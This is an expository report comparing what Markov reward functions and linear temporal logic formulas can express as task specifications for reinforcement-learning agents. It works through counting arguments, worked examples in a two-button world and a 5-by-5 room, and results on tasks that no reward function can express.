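# What temporal logic and Markov reward functions can express when used to give tasks to learning agents

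## What are a Markov reward function and a temporal-logic specification?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a robot or program that chooses actions) improves its behaviour by trying actions and observing the results. Designers usually specify the agent's task with a reward function, which assigns a number to each step, and the agent learns to collect as much reward as it can. They can instead use a formula of temporal logic, a formal language for describing how events unfold over time. The formula is true or false of a whole sequence of events, and the agent learns to act so that it is true. Wang, Trimbach and colleagues (2020) observed in *Teaching a Robot Tasks of Arbitrary Complexity via Human Feedback* that rewards that ignore history can specify only finitely many behaviours in a finite environment, while temporal logic can express infinitely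 many distinct tasks.

### Environments and policies

An environment consists of a finite number n of states, a finite number m of actions, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action. These probabilities are Markov, meaning they depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Textbooks usually add a reward function and call the result a Markov decision process. This report instead keeps the environment separate from the objective, as Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) do in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, in order to compare different objectives in the same environment.

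Two environments serve as running examples. The first comes from Wang and colleagues, who had people train a simulated robot in a room of 5 by 5 squares with a table, a chair, a charger and a fridge. The state is the robot's square, so n = 25. The robot can move up, right, down or left, or stay where it is, so m = 5. The second is a toy world with a single state and two buttons, L and R, so n = 1 and m = 2. Pressing a button doesn't change the state, so the state doesn't record which button the agent pressed last.

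A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Under a memoryless policy (often called "stationary"), the choice depends only on the current state. If the policy is also deterministic, the agent always takes the same action in the same state, so in the room such a policy assigns one action to each square. A memoryless policy can also be random, in which case the agent draws a new action each time it visits a state (*Robust Markov Decision Processes*, 2026). Under a history-dependent policy, the choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. The button world has only two deterministic memoryless policies, "always L" and "always R". Alternating between L and R is history-dependent because the agent has to know its last action.

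### Rewards

A Markov reward function assigns each step a number based on the current state, the action and the next state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) lets the function depend on all three or on fewer of them, but never on history. In the room, one such function gives 1 for every step that ends at the charger, −1 for every step that ends at the chair, and 0 for all other steps. A function that gives a bonus for reaching the charger only if the robot has already been to the table is not a Markov reward function in this environment, because the robot's square doesn't show whether it has been to the table.

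The agent adds up its rewards with a discount factor γ, a number below 1 by which the weight of a reward shrinks with each step of delay. If the rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the discounted return is

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots$$

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and a robot reaches the charger on its fourth step, then stays there, collecting a reward of 1 each time. Its return is 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + … = 7.29. If it had arrived one step sooner, the return would be 8.1. Wang and colleagues also interpret γ as the probability that the agent continues collecting rewards after each step rather than stopping for good. A low γ makes the agent favor early rewards. They used 0.99999 in their experiments, so a reward lost very little value with each step of delay.

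Because the environment and the policy may both involve chance, the agent aims to maximise the expected discounted return, the average return over all the sequences of events the policy might produce. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected discounted return.

Much of what follows relies on a standard theorem. For every finite environment, Markov reward function and discount factor below 1, some deterministic, memoryless policy is optimal among all policies, including history-dependent ones. *Measurized Markov Decision Processes* (2024) restates a general version from a 1996 textbook by Hernández-Lerma and Lasserre, and *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) treats the existence of an optimal policy in the finite case as well known.

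The theorem allows ties between policies. Suppose pressing L gives a reward of 1 and pressing R gives 0, with γ = 0.9 again. "Always L" then has a return of 10, while alternating from L has a return of 1 + 0.81 + 0.6561 + …, or about 5.26. Now suppose both buttons give a reward of 1. Every policy then has a return of 10, so the alternating policy is optimal, but so is every other policy.

### Temporal logic

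Linear temporal logic (LTL) goes back to a 1977 paper by Amir Pnueli. Engineers first used it to specify how computer systems should behave, so that they could verify the systems' behavior. *Jaxolotl* (2026) describes its growing use for learning agents that train on many tasks at once.

A temporal-logic specification is built from propositions, which are basic statements that are true or false at each step. For the room, they are "table", "chair", "charger" and "fridge", each true when the robot is at that object. A labelling function lists which propositions are true in each state, and the list for an empty square is empty. The button world has only one state, so labels on states would be useless. The labels have to go on steps instead, so that proposition L is true at a step if the agent presses L at that step. Subramani and colleagues label steps in all their environments.

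Formulas combine propositions with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), and with four operators about time. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, set out the exact rules, which evaluate a formula at a particular step of an endless course of events:

- X φ ("next") is true at a step if φ is true at the step after it.
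- F φ ("eventually") is true if φ is true at that step or at some later one.
- G φ ("always") is true if φ is true at that step and at every later one.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true if ψ is true at that step or some later one, and φ is true at every step before that, counting from the present.

A formula is true of a whole course of events if it is true at step 0. Note that "eventually" includes the present moment. Note also that "until" contains a promise: if ψ never comes true, φ U ψ is false, however faithfully φ holds. (Some authors draw F as a diamond and G as a box. Wang and colleagues do, and they leave out "next".)

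Suppose, for example, that the robot starts on an empty square, moves to the table, crosses another empty square to the fridge and stays there forever. The LTL formula F(table ∧ F fridge) means "go to the table and then to the fridge". We evaluate it on this path from the inside out.

| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 and all later steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propositions true | none | table | none | fridge |
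| F fridge | true | true | true | true |
| table ∧ F fridge | false | true | false | false |
| F(table ∧ F fridge) | true | true | false | false |

The formula is true of this course of events because the last row has "true" under step 0, and only step 0 counts. By step 2 the formula has become false, because the robot will never see the table again.

The formula (¬table) U fridge means "get to the fridge without touching the table on the way". It is true if "fridge" is true at some step and "table" is false at every earlier step. Here "fridge" is true only from step 3 onward, and the robot was at the table at step 1, so the formula is false.

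Four tasks for the room, adapted from those of Wang and colleagues, will come up again:

| Task in English | Formula |
|---|---|
| Visit both the table and the fridge | F table ∧ F fridge |
| Reach the charger, avoiding the table on the way | (¬table) U charger |
| Go to the table and then to the fridge | F(table ∧ F fridge) |
| Patrol between the table and the fridge for ever | G F(table ∧ F fridge) |

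The formulas are precise where the English may be ambiguous. The avoidance formula restricts the robot only until it reaches the charger, so it may bump into the table any number of times after that. The formula for visiting in order allows the robot to visit the fridge before the table, as long as it visits the fridge again after the table. The patrol formula is true as long as the robot keeps visiting both places forever, even if it visits the table five times for each visit to the fridge.

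The order of nested operators also matters. G F fridge means that the robot keeps coming back to the fridge, whereas F G fridge means that from some point on it never leaves. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) uses the F G pattern for a classic control problem, swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there. Joining formulas with "and" can specify a patrol with prohibitions. In *PlatoLTL* (2026), for example, a robot must carry a cube back and forth between two positions forever while never taking it to two others.

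Translation can still go wrong. One of the examples from Wang and colleagues is a ban on visiting x unless the agent has visited y exactly once. Their formula is

((G ¬x) ∨ ((¬x) U y)) ∧ G(y → (y U (G ¬y)))

The left half of the formula requires the agent to avoid x until it has been to y. The right half forbids the agent from returning to y after leaving it. That is stricter than the English sentence, because an agent that visits y twice and never goes near x obeys the ban as worded but violates the formula.

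### What the agent maximises

A formula is true or false of a single course of events, but a policy in a random environment can produce many. The policy's satisfaction probability is the chance that it produces a course of events that makes the formula true. Suppose the robot's wheels sometimes slip, so that its route past the chair ends in a collision one time in ten. A policy that follows this route once and then stops somewhere safe satisfies G ¬chair with probability 0.9. The agent looks for the policy with the highest satisfaction probability, just as it looks for the one with the highest expected return when the task is given by rewards.

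The theorem about memoryless policies does not carry over to LTL because, as Yang and colleagues point out, the best policy for an LTL formula generally depends on history. In the button world, for example, the formula L ∧ X R means "press L now and R next". An agent that can remember its first press satisfies this with probability 1. A memoryless policy has to press L with the same probability p at every step, so it satisfies the formula with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. A later section discusses whether it helps to build the missing memory into the state, with devices such as automata and reward machines.

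LTL also has a variant for sequences that end, called LTLf. *Do It for HER* (2026) takes the standard rules for LTLf from a 2013 paper by De Giacomo and Vardi. In LTLf, "always" means at every step up to and including the last, and "eventually" means at some step no later than the last.

### Three meanings of "expressing a task"

Abel and colleagues separate the question of what a task is from the question of which signal can convey it to an agent. People who ask whether a reward function can express a task often mean different things by "task", and at least three definitions are in use.

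In the simplest view, the task is a single policy, and a reward function expresses it by making that policy optimal or, in a stricter version, the only optimal policy. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) finds that a Markov reward function can express any deterministic memoryless policy in this sense, and calls the problem "rather trivial". A reward function can do this by giving 1 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise, since no other policy can then do better.

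A designer may instead have a set of acceptable policies in mind. Abel and colleagues then require a reward function that gives every policy in the set the highest expected return and every policy outside it a lower one. They also study a looser version, in which acceptable policies may differ in return as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable policy. They consider only deterministic memoryless policies. Under this restriction, a reward of 1 for either button in the button world meets the stricter requirement for the set containing "always L" and "always R". It no longer does if history-dependent policies are included, because the alternating policy is then optimal too.

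The most demanding view is that a task is a policy ordering, a ranking of all policies from better to worse with ties allowed. A reward function expresses the task if expected returns put the policies in that order. Subramani and colleagues adopt this view, as do Skalse and Abate, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimal policy, so it matters how the objective ranks the flawed policies that training does find. Abel and colleagues make a similar point with a small grid that contains a goal and a fire. If the task is only "reach the goal as quickly as possible", an agent that walks into the fire ranks the same as one that idles at the start.

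The same three meanings apply to formulas, with satisfaction probability in place of expected return, and a reward function and a formula can state the same task under one meaning but different tasks under another. In the button world, suppose the reward function gives a reward of 1 for L and 0 for R, and the formula is G L, "always press L". Both make "always L" the only optimal policy among the memoryless ones, so they state the same task if a task is a single policy or a set of policies. They differ in how they rank imperfect agents. If one agent presses L with probability 0.99 at each step and another with probability 0.5, their expected returns with γ = 0.9 are 9.9 and 5, but their satisfaction probabilities are both zero because each will eventually press R. The reward function therefore ranks the first agent well above the second, while the formula ranks them equally. What rewards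 and formulas can express, as discussed in later sections, depends on which meaning is used and on whether history-dependent policies count.

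## How many different tasks can each express in a finite environment?

Wang and colleagues wrote that, in an environment with n states and m actions, Markov reward functions can express only mⁿ distinct behaviours, whereas "the number of distinct temporal tasks is countably infinite". Countably infinite means that there are infinitely many tasks, but they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This one-sentence comparison helped to motivate a method for teaching a robot long tasks built up from short ones, but neither the method nor its proofs depend on it.

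They qualified the sentence in a footnote, acknowledging that one could treat each of the uncountably many reward functions as a separate task, since any two different reward functions lead to different behaviour in some environment. They added that they had not formally analysed what rewards and temporal logic can each express. The first author's doctoral thesis, *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition* (Wang, 2020), repeated the sentence and the footnote unchanged. The missing analysis needs little more than arithmetic, but the answer depends heavily on what one counts.

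### Counting what rewards make optimal

A deterministic memoryless policy assigns one action to each state, so with n states and m actions there are mⁿ such policies. For every reward function, at least one of them is optimal, by the standard theorem on memoryless policies, and each of them is optimal for some reward function. So although there are uncountably many reward functions, an agent that follows an optimal policy of this kind for each one can have at most mⁿ different policies. That is 2¹ = 2 in the button world and 5²⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁷, in the room.

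This figure counts lists, and different lists can produce the same events. In a two-state example from Abel and colleagues, the agent never reaches the second state, so two policies that differ only there have the same return under every reward function. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats such policies as interchangeable because they lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities. Suppose the robot always starts on the same square, its moves never fail, and it reaches the charger on its fourth step and stays there. It visits only five squares, and the actions its policy assigns to the other 20 make no difference, so 5²⁰ policies (nearly 10¹⁴) produce the same events. The overcount disappears if the robot may start anywhere, as it did in most of the simulations by Wang and colleagues.

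The figure mⁿ also leaves out ties between actions, although "press whatever you like" is a different task from "always press L". Skalse and Abate cover ties by proving that a set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some reward function exactly when you can build it by choosing a non-empty set of allowed actions in each state and collecting all the policies that only ever take allowed actions.

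To prove this, let the reward be 0 for taking an allowed action and −1 for taking any other. A policy that takes only allowed actions has a return of 0, which is the maximum, and a policy that sometimes takes others has a negative expected return. For the other direction, any reward function determines, for each state and action, the expected return from taking that action there and behaving optimally afterwards. These expected returns are the same for all optimal policies. The allowed actions in each state are those with the highest expected return, since a policy is optimal exactly when it takes only those actions.

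(The rule is exact only if "optimal" means doing as well as possible from every state. If only the return from one starting square matters, a forbidden action on a square the robot never visits costs nothing.)

A state with m actions has 2ᵐ sets of actions, or 2ᵐ − 1 without the empty one. Over n states the number of tasks is therefore

$$(2^m - 1)^n$$

For the button world this gives 3 tasks, which allow only L, only R, or both. For the room it gives 31²⁵, or about 2 × 10³⁷, which is finite but far too many to try one by one. A designer who had tried a billion of the room's tasks every second since the Big Bang would have tried less than a ten-billionth of them.

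The proof also applies to agents that remember their full history. Such an agent is optimal if and only if it never takes a forbidden action. Allowing history-dependent policies therefore doesn't change the count, which will matter for the comparison with temporal logic.

Even so, rewards can express a small share of the tasks that one could describe by listing acceptable policies. With two states and two actions, there are four deterministic memoryless policies and so 15 non-empty sets of them, of which rewards can single out (2² − 1)² = 9. The room has 5²⁵ such policies. The number of sets of these policies has about 9 × 10¹⁶ digits, while the number of sets that rewards can single out has 38 digits.

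### Counting formulas and their meanings

There are only countably many formulas, because each is a finite string of symbols from a finite set, so we can list them all in order of length. For the room, the set consists of the four propositions, the four connectives and the four temporal operators. Brackets are unnecessary if each operator is written before what it applies to. The patrol task then becomes the six-symbol string G F ∧ table F fridge.

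Twelve symbols can form about 5 × 10³⁶ strings of at most 34 symbols, and many of those are not formulas. Markov rewards can express more tasks than that in the same room, 2 × 10³⁷. The longest mission in the experiments of Wang and colleagues takes seven symbols, and only about 39 million strings are that short or shorter. So temporal logic can express more tasks than Markov rewards only if very long formulas are allowed. At the lengths people write, its advantage must come from which tasks it can express and how easily a person can put them together.

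Having infinitely many formulas doesn't guarantee infinitely many tasks. *Refinement Calculus of Reactive Systems* (2014) defines the meaning of an LTL formula as the set of all sequences that satisfy it. By that definition, F R, F F R and F F F R express the same task, because "eventually eventually" means the same as "eventually". A language can even have infinitely many formulas but only a few meanings. Without temporal operators, for example, formulas in the button world can describe only the first press. However long they are, they have only four meanings: the first press is L, it is R, it is either, or it is neither (for contradictions such as L ∧ R).

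We therefore need a separate argument to show that there are infinitely many meanings, and the button world is enough for one. It has a task "press R for the first time at step k" for each k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The formula is R for k = 0, L ∧ X R for k = 1, and L ∧ X(L ∧ X R) for k = 2. Each further step of delay wraps the previous formula in another "L ∧ X( )". If an agent first presses R at step 5, its course of events makes the formula for k = 5 true and all the others false. No two of these formulas have the same meaning, so even a world with one state and two actions has infinitely many temporal tasks.

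These formulas use "next", which Wang and colleagues left out of their list of operators, though Wang includes it in the thesis. Without "next", LTL cannot count steps. For example, no formula is true of L, R, R, R, … and false of L, L, R, R, R, …. But formulas can still require a given number of switches between the buttons. F(L ∧ F R) means "press L and at some later point R", F(L ∧ F(R ∧ F L)) requires a return to L after that, and each additional layer requires one more switch. LTL can therefore express infinitely many tasks even without "next".

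This does require an environment in which the agent's choices can change the course of events. With one state and one action, only one course of events is possible. Every formula is either true or false of it, so the choice of formula cannot affect what the agent does.

### The count depends on what the agent can remember

The first-press tasks differ in meaning, but an agent may not be able to act on the difference. An agent limited to deterministic memoryless policies has only two options, "always L" and "always R". The second meets the task for k = 0, but both fail with certainty for every larger k. For this agent, the formulas for k = 1, k = 2 and k = 1,000 therefore all express the same impossible task.

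LTL can express only three tasks for such an agent. Each of its two policies produces a single course of events, so a formula is true of both, of neither, or of one. If it is true of both or neither, the policies tie. The possible tasks are therefore "always L is best", "always R is best" and "they are equally good", which are exactly the three that Markov rewards can express. In larger environments, LTL formulas may be able to make more sets of policies optimal than rewards can, but the number is still finite. There are only mⁿ policies, so at most 2^(mⁿ) − 1 non-empty sets of them could be optimal.

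Randomising helps a little. The task for k = 1 is the earlier example L ∧ X R, which a memoryless agent satisfies at best a quarter of the time. For general k, an agent that presses R with probability p at every step succeeds with probability

$$(1-p)^k \, p$$

The derivative is zero where 1 − p = kp, so the best choice is p = 1/(k + 1). This is the intuitive answer, since an agent that has to press R once in k + 1 steps should press it with that frequency.

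| k | Formula | Best success rate, deterministic and memoryless | Best success rate, randomised and memoryless | Best success rate, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | R | 1 | 1 (p = 1) | 1 |
| 1 | L ∧ X R | 0 | 0.25 (p = 1/2) | 1 |
| 2 | L ∧ X(L ∧ X R) | 0 | 0.15 (p = 1/3) | 1 |
| 3 | L ∧ X(L ∧ X(L ∧ X R)) | 0 | 0.11 (p = 1/4) | 1 |
| 9 | the same pattern, with nine L's | 0 | 0.04 (p = 1/10) | 1 |

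Strictly speaking, the randomising agent already has infinitely many tasks, because each k requires a different p. No Markov reward function can make any one of these mixtures uniquely optimal. If the buttons give different rewards, the agent should always press the better one, and if they give the same reward, every p is equally good. But this extra expressiveness is of limited use, since the formula for k = 9 determines which p the agent should use, yet the agent still fails 96 times in 100 when using it.

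It matters that the agent makes a new random choice at each step. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) uses a hallway, where an agent can go left or right, to show that picking a direction at random once and sticking with it differs from picking at random at every step. In the button world, an agent that tosses a coin once and then presses the chosen button forever never meets a first-press task with k above 0.

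An agent with enough memory to count steps avoids this difficulty. It presses L until step k and then presses R, so it succeeds every time. This requires k + 1 internal states, one for each step from 0 to k. An agent with ten internal states can complete only the tasks for k = 0 to 9 with certainty, so a fixed amount of memory again limits how many first-press tasks an agent can complete reliably.

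The claim of Wang and colleagues is therefore right for agents with unlimited memory. Such an agent can use its memory to distinguish infinitely many temporal tasks, but Markov rewards can still set it only three, because using memory never helps it earn more of a Markov reward. For a deterministic memoryless agent in the button world, the two ways of specifying tasks can express the same number of tasks. Wang and colleagues mention neither condition when they make the claim, although they note elsewhere in the paper that the optimal policy for a temporal task may depend on history.

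### Counting rankings instead of best policies

So far a task has been a set of best policies. If a task is instead an ordering of policies, the number of expressible tasks changes, and it increases most for rewards.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* gives an example with two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, "go to 0" and "go to 1". The agent starts in either state with equal probability, and the discount factor is 0.5. The four deterministic memoryless policies are "always go to 0", "always go to 1", "stay put" and "switch every time". There are 24 ways to rank these policies without ties, and reward functions can produce 12 of those rankings.

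The other 12 are out of reach because the four returns are not independent. In this environment, whatever the rewards,

$$J_{\text{always 0}} + J_{\text{always 1}} = 1.5\,J_{\text{stay}} + 0.5\,J_{\text{switch}}$$

where J is a policy's expected return. It follows, for instance, that "always go to 0" and "always go to 1" can't both beat both of the others. For an example of a ranking that is possible, let the agent earn 0 for staying in state 0, 3 for moving from 0 to 1, 2 for moving from 1 to 0, and 1 for staying in state 1. The returns are then 1 for "always go to 0", 1 for "stay put", 3 for "always go to 1" and 5 for "switch every time". This ranking has a tie at the bottom. If ties count, reward functions can produce 25 of the 75 possible rankings. The same environment thus has four tasks if a task is a single policy, nine if it is a set of best policies, and 25 if it is a ranking.

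All these numbers are finite because there are finitely many policies to rank. If randomised policies are ranked too, the number of tasks can be infinite. Suppose the button world has a third button, and pressing A, B and C gives rewards of 1, x and 0, where x is between 0 and 1. The best policy is "always A" whatever x is, so by the earlier count all these reward functions set the same task. "Always B" has an average reward of x per step, and a policy that presses A with probability q and C otherwise has an average of q. So the mixture with q = 0.5 is better than "always B" if x is 0.3 and worse if x is 0.7. For any two different values of x, there is a q between them, and the mixture with that q is better than "always B" under one reward function and worse under the other. Each of the uncountably many values of x therefore gives a different ranking.

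*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* proves that if two reward functions rank the memoryless policies of an environment differently, and neither rates all policies equally, then they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The two rankings can't differ only by one having ties where the other has preferences.

With two buttons, a Markov reward function can express only three tasks. The expected return depends only on how often the agent presses L, with later presses counting less, so either more L is better, more R is better, or all behavior is equally good.

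| What counts as a task | Two buttons: rewards | Two buttons: formulas | Three buttons: rewards | Three buttons: formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best policies among the deterministic memoryless ones | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| The best policies among all policies, including history-dependent ones | 3 | countably infinite | 7 | countably infinite |
| A ranking of all policies | 3 | countably infinite | uncountably infinite | countably infinite |

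Wang and colleagues made roughly the comparison in the middle row and found that rewards express fewer tasks. If tasks are defined as rankings and there are more than two buttons, the bottom row gives the opposite result. This reversal matters little in practice. A computer stores x with limited precision, which leaves only finitely many values, and the extra rankings only add ever finer trade-offs between A, B and C, none of which can make an agent press R for the first time at step 2.

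### Letting the environment vary

In their footnote, Wang and colleagues argue differently that there are uncountably many reward tasks. They consider only optimal behaviour but let the environment change. In support, they cite *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), which studied how an agent could work out a person's reward function by watching that person act optimally in a series of tasks.

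The footnote is slightly too strong, because some different reward functions have the same optimal policies in every environment. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to every state's reward, never changes the optimal policies. For example, with four states, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) have the same optimal policies as (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), which we get by subtracting 1 and dividing by 3. They also proved that these are the only exceptions. If we rescale every non-constant reward function so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, any two that still differ have different optimal policies in some environment.

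Amin and colleagues have a stricter result, in which only adding a constant to the hidden reward is harmless, because each of their tasks adds its own known reward to the person's hidden one. Doubling the hidden reward changes its weight relative to the known reward, which can change the best policy.

Their method for finding the hidden reward shows how an environment can be used to distinguish reward functions. The method sets the reward of one reference state to 0. In every other state, one action keeps the person there and the other moves them to the reference state, which they can never leave. A person who stays in a state reveals that its hidden reward and the known reward add up to at least 0, and a person who leaves reveals that they add up to 0 or less. By adjusting the known reward and requesting another demonstration, the agent can halve the range of possible values each time, for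 all states at once. If the hidden rewards lie between −1 and 1, twenty demonstrations narrow each one down to a range of about two millionths.

So the footnote's conclusion still holds after the correction. Even if reward functions that differ only in units count as the same, three states, with rewards 1, x and 0, are enough to give uncountably many reward functions, any two of which produce different behaviour in some environment. But this count depends on a free choice of environments. A designer with one robot in one room faces the smaller number, mⁿ, which counts the behaviours that reward functions can produce in a single environment.

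### Behaviours that no formula singles out

Temporal logic formulas can express infinitely many tasks in the button world, but not all of them. A deterministic history-dependent policy there amounts to an endless sequence of L's and R's. *A Metric for Linear Temporal Logic* (2018) turns sequences like these into numbers by writing 1 when a proposition is true and 0 when it is false, then reading the result as a binary fraction, so 1, 0, 1, 1, … becomes 0.1011…. Every number from 0 to 1 can be produced this way. There are uncountably many such numbers, and therefore uncountably many sequences, but only countably many formulas. Almost every policy of this kind therefore has no formula that singles it out.

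Some sequences have an LTL formula that is true of them alone. For example, L ∧ X G R is true only of a single L followed by R forever, and L ∧ G(L → X R) ∧ G(R → X L) is true only of the sequence that alternates between L and R, starting with L. By a standard result in automata theory, any LTL formula that is true of some sequence is true of one that eventually repeats a fixed block forever. The sequence with R at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on through the square numbers, and L at all other steps, never settles into a repeating block, so no formula can be true of it alone.

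Any language with a finite alphabet and finite specifications, including English, has the same shortage, so the shortage alone doesn't count against LTL. But LTL also can't express some tasks that are easy to state. *The logic of temporal domination* (2023) extends LTL with an operator that compares running counts, and proves that the extended language can express a property that LTL cannot. In the button world, this property is that the number of R presses so far never exceeds the number of L presses by more than some fixed margin.

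## Which tasks can no Markov reward function express?

Markov reward functions also cannot express some tasks, even in an environment with only two states. Abel and colleagues looked for such tasks to test the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's 2004 proposal that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. They imagine a designer, Alice, who wants a learning agent, Bob, to carry out a task. Alice knows the environment and can define the task in any terms she likes. She then has to find a Markov reward function under which Bob's returns agree with that task.

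Alice's task can be a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories. An ordering of policies may leave some of them unranked. An ordering of trajectories ranks courses of events of a fixed length, so Alice can ask Bob to reach a goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, to get to a halfway point within twenty. She always compares returns from one fixed starting state. Abel and colleagues prove that each of the three forms includes tasks that no Markov reward function can express.

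### Using each action in exactly one state

One small example proves the theorem for all three forms. It has two states, stations A and B, and two actions, pulling a red lever or pulling a blue lever. The agent starts at A, and either action takes it to the other station. Alice wants the agent to use each colour at exactly one station, so two policies are acceptable: red at A and blue at B, or blue at A and red at B. The two policies that use the same colour at both stations are unacceptable.

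A policy is optimal exactly when it takes only the best actions in each state. The agent visits both stations whatever it does, so if both acceptable policies are optimal, red and blue must both be best actions at each station. "Always red" and "always blue" are then optimal too, so a Markov reward function can't make the right choice at B depend on the choice at A.

Arithmetic gives the same result and a little more. With γ = 0.9, a policy's return is 5.26 times the reward for its lever at A plus 4.74 times the reward for its lever at B. Writing the colour at A first, we get

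$$J_{\text{red, blue}} + J_{\text{blue, red}} = J_{\text{red, red}} + J_{\text{blue, blue}}$$

because each side contains the reward for every lever exactly once, with the same weights. If both acceptable policies beat both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. So the task fails even in the looser version, in which acceptable policies needn't tie. It also fails as an ordering of policies, since a set of acceptable policies is just an ordering with two ranks. And it fails as an ordering of two-step trajectories, whose returns obey the same equation with weights of 1 and 0.9.

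Alice can't solve this problem by choosing a different discount factor or changing where the levers take the agent. For example, if pulling red at A left the agent at A, its choice at B would never matter, so "red, blue" would tie with "red, red".

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates the theorem informally, saying that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that Markov rewards can't express. This is slightly too strong, because the button world has only one state and rewards can express all three of its non-empty sets of deterministic memoryless policies. The statement holds for every environment with n ≥ 2 states and m ≥ 2 actions, because these have more sets of policies than the (2ᵐ − 1)ⁿ that rewards can express.

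### Always moving in the same direction

Abel and colleagues also give the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid. In the 5 by 5 room, it has four acceptable policies: always up, always right, always down and always left. Suppose the robot may start on any square. If all four policies are optimal, so is every policy that mixes them by choosing any of the four directions on each square. There are 4²⁵ such policies, or about 10¹⁵, and nearly all of them make the robot change direction. Skalse and Abate use the same example.

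The example is weaker if the robot has a fixed start, as Abel and colleagues assume. If it always starts on the centre square, the reward can be 0 for moving in any of the four directions from that square, for moving right on the two squares to its right, for moving up on the two squares above it, and so on, and −1 for everything else. An optimal robot then picks a direction, walks straight to the wall and keeps pushing against it. This is all Alice could ever see of the task. Strictly speaking, the task is still inexpressible, but only because "always right" ties with policies that differ from it on squares the robot never reaches.

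In a summary of their paper, Abel and colleagues describe a task without this weakness. A robot has to go all the way round an obstacle, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Both routes pass through the same squares, so if both routes are optimal, both directions are optimal in every square. If the loop has eight squares, there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign a direction to each square, and only two of them take the robot round. The other 254 leave it moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares forever, but earn the same reward as the two that complete the loop.

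### Finding a reward function, or showing that there is none

Alice doesn't need a new argument for every task, because Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. A policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards. The weight for each state and action is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. The algorithm can calculate these weights from the environment, so only the rewards are unknown. Each of Alice's requirements is then a linear equation or inequality in the rewards, and linear programming, a standard method for such problems, can solve them together.

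For a set of acceptable policies, the equations require them all to have the same return, and the inequalities require every unacceptable policy to have a return lower by at least a margin ε. The program looks for the rewards that make ε as large as possible. The rewards must stay within fixed limits, since otherwise doubling them all would double the margin. If the largest ε is positive, Alice has her reward function, and if it is zero, none exists. For the levers, the equation above rules out any ε greater than zero.

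The room has 5²⁵ policies, too many to compare the acceptable ones with every other policy. The algorithm compares them only with the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. Each acceptable policy in the room has at most 25 × 4 = 100 of these.

This is enough because, by a standard result, we can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering its return. If we improve an acceptable policy this way, we can't leave the acceptable set, because the first policy outside it would be a fringe policy, and those are all worse. So we end at an optimal policy that is acceptable. If we improve an unacceptable policy until we reach that same optimal policy, we must enter the acceptable set at some point, and the last policy before we do is on the fringe. The unacceptable policy is therefore no better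 than a fringe policy, which is worse than every acceptable one.

The running time is polynomial in the size of the environment and of Alice's list of demands, and the method extends to several environments that share states and actions. But the list can be enormous. A complete ordering of the room's policies would have 5²⁵ entries.

The algorithm also needs to be able to use any number as a reward. Abel and colleagues prove that if only the values 0 and 1 are available, finding rewards that match an ordering of policies is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would provide fast methods for a huge class of puzzles that most computer scientists believe have none. Their proof turns one of these puzzles into a problem for Alice. The puzzle is a list of clauses about statements p, q, r and so on, such as "at least one of p, q and r is true" or "at least one of p, q and r is false". Solving it means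 deciding whether some choice of true or false for each statement satisfies every clause.

In the matching environment, the agent acts once and lands in an end state worth 0 or 1, so each policy is a single action:

- One action always leads to a first end state and another always leads to a second. Alice ranks the first action below the second, which forces the two states to be worth 0 and 1.
- Each statement has two end states, "p" and "not p", and an action that leads to each of them half the time. Alice ranks this action strictly between the first two, so exactly one of "p" and "not p" is worth 1.
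- For each clause, an action leads to the states "p", "q" and "r" with equal probability. If at least one statement must be true, Alice ranks the action above the worst one. If at least one must be false, she ranks it below the best one.

Rewards of 0 and 1 that produce this ordering solve the puzzle. If Alice could use fractions, she could set "p", "not p" and all the others to 0.5, which would satisfy all her demands without deciding whether any statement is true.

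### How common are inexpressible tasks?

Abel and colleagues ran their algorithm on random tasks in small environments, with 200 tasks for each data point. The environment normally had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and randomly chosen transition probabilities. A task was normally a set of two acceptable policies out of the 81 deterministic memoryless ones. They then varied the number of states, actions and acceptable policies, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, and how much the acceptable policies differed from each other.

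In nearly every setting, some tasks were inexpressible. The share that rewards could express fell as the number of acceptable policies rose, and fell most strikingly as those policies became less alike. This fits the argument about mixtures, because when two acceptable policies differ in more states, more mixtures of them are just as good. Abel and colleagues warn that the trends may be specific to the environments they used. A random set of policies would also be odd for a designer to want, so the experiment can't show how often real tasks are inexpressible.

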